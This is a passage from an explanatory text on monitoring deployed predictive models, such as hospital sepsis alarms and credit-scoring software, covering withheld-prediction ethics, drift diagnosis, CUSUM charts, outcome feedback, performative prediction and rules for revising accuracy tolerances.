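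Consent is also a problem. Volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so measuring accuracy only on volunteers would bias the result. A random group avoids this bias only if the hospital doesn't ask permission, and patients in the group may reasonably assume that their doctors are using every available tool. Hiding the score at whole clinics treats everyone at a clinic alike, but it makes care depend on where a patient lives.

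Chislett and colleagues reply that giving every patient a prediction also harms people. Medicine changes, so the hospital will have to update the model. Without a group of patients whose predictions were withheld, it would have to use records that treatment has distorted, and the updated model could then give high-risk patients falsely low scores. That harm could affect every later patient, while withholding predictions affects a limited group. Doctors still examine the patients in that group as usual and can give them any treatment.

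This reply is persuasive for a model such as SPARRA, which predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for people in Scotland. General practitioners can look up the scores, which are recalculated monthly, and weigh them with everything else they know about a patient. Missing one score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. With a sepsis alarm, a delay could kill someone, and a patient already ill in hospital cannot freely consent. Chislett and colleagues conclude that withholding Epic's alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. They also recognise that the more dangerous it is for a patient to have no score, the more dangerous an inaccurate score usually is.

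Chislett and colleagues' conclusion about Epic's model assumes that its alerts help patients, which the evaluations described earlier leave in doubt. They accept that there can be genuine uncertainty when a model is first introduced. That is the best time for a hospital to run a randomised trial of a sepsis alarm, because it can't yet know whether wards with the alarm will do better than wards without it. If the trial shows that the alarm saves lives, the hospital should give it to every ward and then rely on causal estimates, even though they are less certain than trial results.

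## Revising a tolerance after deployment

A hospital may find that its sepsis alarm's accuracy has fallen below the limit a year after approval. The hospital can repair the model, change the operating threshold, change the tolerance or withdraw the alarm. The right choice depends on why the accuracy fell.

### Finding the cause

If the alarm's measured sensitivity drops, the hospital should first check whether chance could explain it. Suppose the true sensitivity is still 80% and the hospital sees 40 sepsis cases a quarter. In about one of every eleven quarters, the alarm will detect 28 or fewer of the 40, and its sensitivity will appear to have dropped to 70% or lower. Retraining the model or loosening the limit in response would be a mistake. The hospital should leave the alarm unchanged and collect more cases, unless the drop is so large that waiting would be dangerous.

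Drift often shows up in the model's inputs. If the laboratory replaces the machine that measures lactate, a blood marker that rises in sepsis, and the new readings run 10% higher, the recorded values will jump on a known date. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists other sources of drift, including new kinds of patients and changes in treatment. In a system that uses adaptive conformal inference, drift may widen the predicted ranges instead of increasing the number of misses. The usual remedy is to correct the data feed or retrain the model. The limit should stay the same, because a missed case does as much harm as before.

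A change in prevalence mainly affects the positive predictive value. For an alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, this value falls from 30% to 14% if sepsis prevalence falls from 5% to 2%. The model needs no repair, but a higher operating threshold may suit the ward better. A limit based on the consequences of errors depends on prevalence, so it may also have to change. If a missed case is as bad as 19 needless actions and prevalence falls to 0.5%, an alarm with 80% sensitivity needs a specificity above 92% to be better than no alarm. With 90% specificity, this alarm would fail, and the hospital should withdraw it unless another threshold passes. Because the hospital's view of harm has not changed, it can write the formula for the limit into the tolerance and recalculate the limit when prevalence changes.

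Staff may also have started using the alarm where nobody tested it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians might consult it too early in a stay, at an outpatient visit, or only for difficult cases. The hospital can detect such changes by separating results by place of use. Suppose the sepsis alarm still detects 80 of 100 cases on the general wards but only 22 of 40 in the emergency department, where it is new. Its overall sensitivity falls to 73%, although its performance on the wards has not changed. The hospital should either stop using the alarm in the emergency department or set a separate tolerance for that department and test the alarm there.

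Outcome feedback also lowers measured sensitivity. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, measured sensitivity fell from 80% to 67%, but the number of patients who had the event without an alarm stayed at 100. If the model itself had declined to 67% and 500 patients still had the event, about 167 of them would have had no alarm. A stable number of missed events suggests feedback if treatment has increased and separate evidence shows that it works. In that case, the hospital should keep the model and correct the estimate, using the formulas or withheld outputs described earlier, because retraining on the uncorrected records could do serious damage.

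Several causes can act together. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists a method, CB-PDD, designed to detect whether the model or something outside it caused a change in the data. Even a reliable answer wouldn't be enough to decide what to do, because an outside cause could be a broken sensor, a new kind of patient or a new use of the model.

### Checking repeatedly without too many false alerts

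The hospital has to check often to notice a decline early, but each check could trigger an unnecessary investigation. Suppose it investigates whenever the alarm detects fewer than 75% of the 40 cases in a quarter. Even if the alarm's true sensitivity is still 80%, this rule will trigger at least one investigation in about half of all years.

One remedy is to limit the probability of a false alert over the whole monitoring period and divide that probability among the checks. With 12 quarterly checks and a 10% limit, the hospital would investigate only if the alarm detected 25 or fewer of 40 cases. The chance of a false alert over the three years would be about 9%. But if sensitivity fell to 70%, each check would have only about a 19% chance of revealing the drop, and the hospital would take five quarters on average to notice it.

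#### The cumulative-sum chart

Quarterly checks are slow because each one ignores the earlier quarters. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small signs of decline from one patient to the next. Suppose 30% of sepsis alerts were right when the hospital accepted the alarm. A simple chart works like this:

1. Choose a reference value between the accepted performance and the decline that the hospital wants to catch, for example 25%.
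2. After each alert, add 0.25 to a running total if the patient does not develop sepsis, and subtract 0.75 if the patient does.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero, so that a good period last year cannot hide a bad one now.
4. Investigate when the total crosses a control limit.

The running total rises by 0.25 after each false alert and falls by 0.75 after each correct one, but never goes below zero. If sepsis follows only the third of six alerts, the total goes 0.25, 0.50, 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75. While 30% of alerts are correct, the total tends to fall by 0.05 per alert, so it stays near zero. If only 15% are correct, it rises by 0.10 per alert on average and crosses a control limit of 10 after about 100 alerts.

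To set the control limit, a statistician simulates many sequences of patients in which performance has not changed, and chooses the limit so that only a set share of the sequences, such as 10%, ever cross it during the whole period. Staff can then check the chart after every patient without raising the probability of a false alert above that share.

A fixed limit can fail when the mix of patients changes or the developer updates the model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore recalculate the limit as each patient arrives. Their procedure simulates sequences of outcomes for the patients seen so far, assuming nothing has changed. It then sets the limit so that a small, planned share of the sequences cross it, and removes those sequences before the next patient. If there are 1,000 sequences and the planned total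 is 10%, 100 may cross over the whole period. The procedure requires an initial set of patients from before any decline, and when that set was small, the simulated charts gave more false alerts than planned.

#### Allowing for treatment

The simple chart is seriously misleading when doctors respond to alerts, because it counts the cases they prevent as false alarms. If treatment prevents half of the predicted sepsis cases, only 15% of alerts will seem right, and the chart will trigger an investigation after about 100 alerts even though the alarm is working.

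The 2022 procedure avoids this by leaving out patients who received extra treatment. The remaining patients mostly have a low predicted risk, so their overall event rate would be misleading. The chart instead compares patients who had the same predicted risk. If the event rate among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% rises from 30% to 40%, the relationship between predicted risk and outcomes has changed.

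This comparison is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, so that treated and untreated patients with the same record would have had the same risk without treatment. The second is that doctors may also use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors treat the patients who look worst, so that only 22% of the untreated patients with a 30% predicted risk have the event. If the true risk then rises to 40% and the bias stays at 8 percentage points, the rate among untreated patients rises to 32%, and the chart still shows the full 10-point increase.

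The second condition fails if doctors start to rely more on their own observations just as the model gets worse. In the researchers' worst simulation, where both changes happened at the same time, the chart's power to detect the decline dropped by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know immediately that the model had declined.

Feng and colleagues also tried the 2022 procedure on past records of 2,434 surgical patients. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation, and patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. The researchers trained the model on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring in December 2019, with a total false-alert probability of 20%. The chart started to rise in May 2020 and crossed its limit late that year. The anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had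 changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart could not separate the effects of these changes, so a hospital would have had to investigate.

When the researchers instead retrained the model after every 10 patients, the chart detected no shift in calibration. They used 40% of the incoming records for retraining and 60% for monitoring, because using the same outcomes for both would have undermined the test.

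#### Why trust weakens the chart

A chart of untreated patients loses information when doctors follow the model closely. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients have a high predicted risk. If doctors ignore the prediction and treat half of them, the chart includes the other 50. If doctors trust the model and treat 98, the chart includes only two, and a serious decline in the model's accuracy among high-risk patients could go unnoticed for a long time.

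The 2022 simulations compared doctors who ignored the predictions, doctors who treated patients at a rate equal to the predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone above 50% and almost nobody below. When the decline was greatest among high-risk patients, more trust in the predictions substantially delayed the alert. When the decline affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference. Ansari and colleagues point out that the delay is an awkward weakness, because the distortion from treatment also grows with trust. The chart can therefore be least sensitive when trust is high, which is also when the hospital's ordinary figures are most misleading.

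A hospital that expects inaccurate predictions for high-risk patients needs other evidence, such as cases in which the AI's prediction was withheld from clinicians, where withholding it is ethical. Extra cases from low-risk patients will not show how accurate the predictions are for high-risk patients.

#### What the chart should track

The 2023 paper compares three things a chart could track in readmission-prediction software: the average positive and negative predictive values, the same values within named groups, and whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. In the simulations, a decline began after 500 patients, and each chart had a 10% probability of a false alert over 4,000 patients.

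Among the charts that accounted for treatment, the third was consistently the most likely to detect the decline. Its alerts are harder to interpret, because a small group, or a model that was poorly calibrated from the start, can also trigger one. A chart that ignored treatment gave the fastest alerts when the decline affected every patient, partly because treatment had already lowered its figures, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

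Feng and colleagues also tested assigning follow-up appointments partly at random. Random assignment sped up detection when the decline was among patients who had the appointment, but slowed it when the decline was among those who did not. A hospital should therefore simulate the changes it fears most before asking patients to accept random assignment.

None of these charts measures how far performance has fallen, as Ansari and colleagues note. A crossed control limit should prompt an investigation, and only a proper measurement of performance can show whether the alarm still meets its tolerance.

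### Three things a revised tolerance can limit

If outcome feedback is the cause, the hospital may need to rewrite its tolerance, because a limit on "sensitivity" can now mean three things. It can apply to the alarm's accuracy against the counterfactual outcome, which is how well it identifies patients who would have had the event without the alarm. It can apply to the alarm's error measured against the events that actually happen with the alarm in use. Or it can apply to the harm that patients suffer when staff use the alarm.

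Three hypothetical hospitals each have 10,000 patients, 500 of whom would have the event without an alarm. The first has an effective treatment. The second has the same alarm, but its treatment prevents no events and causes 30 serious side effects in other patients. The third has a weaker alarm and a better treatment.

| | Sensitivity against the counterfactual outcome | Sensitivity measured on actual events | Patients seriously harmed |
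|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 80% | 67% | 300 |
| Second hospital | 80% | 80% | 530 |
| Third hospital | 60% | 33% | 300 |

Suppose the tolerance requires at least 75% sensitivity or, if it limits harm instead of accuracy, allows at most 400 patients to be seriously harmed. The first hospital fails only when judged on actual events. The second passes both accuracy limits, but its patients would be better off without the alarm. The third fails both accuracy limits, even though its alarm and treatment together protect 200 patients.

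A hospital should decide whether to keep an alarm that prompts treatment by checking whether harm stays within the limit. Counterfactual accuracy helps to show whether a fault lies in the treatment or the model. The second hospital needs a different treatment, while the third could protect more patients with a better model. Accuracy on actual events matters most when staff use the predictions for planning. For example, a manager staffing intensive care for next week needs to know how many patients will need a bed after treatment.

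Harm is also the hardest of the three to attribute, so the hospital needs a comparison group, ideally from a randomised trial, before it can conclude that the alarm prevented 200 events.

### Performative prediction

Under outcome feedback, recent data reflect the deployed model's own effects. Retraining on those data is the obvious repair for a model that no longer fits, but the retrained model will change the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt pioneered the study of this problem in 2020, calling it performative prediction. They treat the data as depending on the model in use, so each model has its own set of outcomes.

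In this theory, a stable model has the smallest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Li and colleagues explain that much research looks for stable models because optimal ones are hard to find when nobody knows in advance how using a model will change the data.

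In the earlier example of patients with a 40% risk, where doctors treat more patients as the predicted risk rises, retraining leads to a stable model. When the model predicts 40%, 20% of patients have the event. The model is retrained on that result and predicts 20%, so doctors treat only half the patients and 30% have the event. The next predictions are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they settle near 27%. At that point the prediction matches the outcome, but more patients have the event than the 20% who did when the model predicted 40%.

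Repeated retraining may also never settle on one prediction. Suppose doctors treat everyone when the predicted risk is above 25% and no one when it is below. If the model predicts 40%, doctors treat everyone and 20% have the event. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so doctors treat no one and 40% have the event. With further retraining, the model alternates between the two predictions. The 2020 paper therefore assumes limited sensitivity, meaning that a small change in the model can cause only a small change in the data.

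### Loosening a system in small steps

Performative risk control, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a similar assumption to keep error within a fixed limit while a system's own use changes the data. It changes the operating threshold but not the tolerance. Of the three choices above, it corresponds to limiting error in the changed world.

Li and colleagues' example is a lender whose software predicts the risk that an applicant will fall seriously behind on payments. The software approves applicants with a low predicted risk and sends the rest to a person. Its strictness ranges from 0, where it approves everyone, to 1, where it approves essentially no one automatically. At a strictness of 0.85, it approves applicants whose predicted risk is at most 15%. The error is the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and then fall seriously behind.

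1. Start at the safest setting, a strictness of 1, where the error is zero.
2. Collect a sample of applicants and their outcomes under the present setting.
3. For each looser setting, calculate the error it would have had on that sample.
4. Add a statistical margin for chance and an allowance for the way applicants will respond to the looser setting.
5. Move to the loosest setting at which the total is within the limit.
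6. Collect new data under that setting and repeat. Stop when the next step would be smaller than a minimum fixed beforehand.

The rule for each step is

measured error + statistical margin + τ × (reduction in strictness) ≤ limit

where τ, the allowance rate, is the largest increase in error that the lender expects applicants' responses to cause for each unit of strictness it gives up.

Suppose the limit is 0.30, the margin is 0.04 and τ is 1.4. On the first sample, a strictness of 0.85 would have had an error of 0.05. The total is 0.05 + 0.04 + 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.30, so the lender may move to 0.85 but no further. It then collects a second sample from applicants who have adapted to the new setting. On this sample, a strictness of 0.80 has an error of 0.19. The total is 0.19 + 0.04 + 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.30, so the lender may now move to 0.80. The second step is smaller because the higher error leaves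 less of the limit to cover applicants' unknown response to the next change.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every setting used along the way stays within the limit. The final setting is also not much stricter than necessary, because its error is at most a chosen distance below the limit. To cover the whole process, the method divides the permitted chance of failure among all the rounds that might be needed. For example, with 90% confidence and up to 100 rounds, each round's margin must hold with 99.9% confidence. If the samples are too small for this, the method stays at the safest setting.

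#### The credit-scoring simulation

The researchers tested the method on a public set of credit records, with an error limit of 0.30, 2,000 samples a round and 90% confidence. In their simulation, every applicant who could get approved by lowering their predicted risk by up to 0.3 did so. The final error was supposed to be no more than 0.082 below the limit, or at least about 0.22.

In this simulation, the setting's true effect on the error was at most 1.38 per unit of strictness. When the allowance rate was at least that high, the method kept the error within the limit, as the proof predicts. Higher allowances led to smaller steps and more rounds. The error also ended within the limit with some rates below 1.38, such as 0.5 and 1.0, so the allowance can be more cautious than a particular case requires.

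The limit of 0.30 was looser than it sounds. The researchers selected the records so that half of the applicants fell seriously behind. Because the error was measured as a share of all applicants, the limit allowed a lender to approve up to 60% of those who fell behind. In the full set of records, only about 7% fell behind, so a lender could have met the same limit by approving everyone.

A second simulation dealt with this by limiting the average loss among the worst-affected 10% of cases. It kept the more realistic 6.4% rate of serious delinquency and needed 10,000 samples per round. Safety-critical failures are usually rare too, so a hospital or chemical plant would probably need large samples.

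#### The assumed bound on influence

The guarantee holds only if τ is at least as large as the system's true influence, which a real organisation doesn't know. Li and colleagues could check this because they had written the rule for how applicants responded. For real use, they suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough τ. If the true influence in the worked example were 2 instead of 1.4, the error after the first step could reach 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.35, which is above the limit.

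A bound could be wrong in ways that early rounds don't reveal. Nurses might keep checking patients for the first few months and then suddenly stop once they trust the alarm. People may also respond slowly, so a sample collected a week after a change might miss most of its effect. An organisation that uses the method should wait long enough between steps for people to respond, take steps smaller than the formula permits, and be ready to return to the previous setting.

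The method also needs a safe starting point. A hospital could start with nurses checking every patient, then gradually let the software exempt some patients from checks. A flood service can't start this way, because people would soon ignore a siren that sounded all the time. Li and colleagues tested their method only in simulations of credit scoring, so there is no evidence yet from a safety-critical trial. For now, the idea of loosening a tolerance in small, measured steps is more useful to a hospital than the mathematical guarantee.

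### When a system's own moves change what it predicts

The response can be much faster when a machine acts on its own predictions. Before changing lanes, a self-driving car has to predict whether the driver behind will leave a gap. That driver may slow down if the car edges over, or close the gap if it waits, so the prediction is only meaningful together with the car's planned move.

An accuracy figure for a self-driving car applies only to the tested combination of prediction model and motion planner, the software that chooses the car's moves. Suppose a model predicts other vehicles' positions to within one metre in 95% of cases while a cautious planner enters only large gaps. The developer then installs a planner that enters smaller ones. Other drivers brake harder or speed up to block the car, and the same model now achieves that accuracy in only 88% of cases. The developer has to test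 the new planner and the model together, with simulated or real drivers who respond to the car. Replaying recorded traffic would not reveal the problem, because the recorded drivers can't react to the new moves.

High accuracy can also be misleading here. A car that pulls out in front of others and predicts that they will brake will usually be right, because they have to brake to avoid a crash. A warehouse robot that drives straight at people can predict just as reliably that they will step aside. At the other extreme, a machine that assumes no one will make room may never find a safe moment to move.

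A tolerance for a self-driving car that merges into traffic should limit harm as well as prediction error, for example by capping how often the car forces another driver to brake hard. It should also limit needless waiting, so that a car can't meet the tolerance by never merging. A developer could slightly reduce the minimum gap for merging in each version, measuring other drivers' reactions before reducing it again. Drivers may react differently to thousands of these cars than to one, so the developer should repeat the measurements as the fleet grows.

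### Rules for changing a tolerance

A missed limit is a reason to investigate, but it does not justify loosening the limit. Outsiders may be unable to tell how much of a change is due to evidence and how much to the failure to meet the limit, as with the loosened goal for tornado warnings. Four rules make a change easier to trust.

1. Write the triggers beforehand. The tolerance should list the events that will reopen it, such as a new treatment, a lasting change in prevalence, a new use or new evidence about the harm of an error. IMDRF suggests specifying thresholds and trends in advance for investigating or updating a device, including a sustained decline in a safety-critical measure and a significant gap between groups of patients.
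2. Get independent approval. The people who approve a new limit should not sell the system or depend on its success, and they should consult those who will suffer the extra errors or respond to them.
3. Record the reason. The record should give the old limit, the new one, the fact that changed and the effect in numbers of people. If a hospital has 400 sepsis cases a year, lowering the minimum sensitivity from 75% to 70% permits 20 more missed cases, and the people approving the change should see that number. The hospital should also keep reporting results against the old limit for some time.
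4. Run a fresh test. The cases that prompted the change can't also show that the system meets the new limit, because someone may have chosen the limit to fit them. The hospital needs new cases and a new acceptance criterion, fixed before anyone sees the results.

A useful way to test a reason for revising a tolerance is to ask whether the same people would have approved the change if the system had passed. A hospital that hires more nurses can handle more false alarms, so it could reasonably lower its specificity limit whether or not the alarm was meeting the old one. But if the hospital has learned only that the alarm's specificity was 72%, it has no good reason to lower the limit to 70%.

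Approval and testing take time, so staff should be free to tighten a limit or switch off a system at once to protect patients. Only loosening a limit should have to wait for all four steps. In the meantime, the hospital can go back to screening by nurses or to an earlier version of the software. IMDRF's draft recommends version control so that manufacturers can trace a failure to a particular version and restore the previous one. The draft describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance. The manufacturer remains legally responsible for monitoring even where it depends on hospitals to collect the data.

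A new version of the model still has to meet the hospital's own limit, and it may need a regulator's approval unless a change control plan already covers it.

If the system cannot meet its tolerance and nobody can justify a different one, the organisation should withdraw the system. IMDRF advises manufacturers that retire a product to keep detailed records and give users a timetable, the reasons and, where possible, an alternative. Replacing a sepsis alarm needs particular care because nurses who have relied on it for years may have lost some of their skill at spotting sepsis without it. The hospital should retrain them and check their performance before it switches the alarm off, unless the alarm is doing immediate harm.
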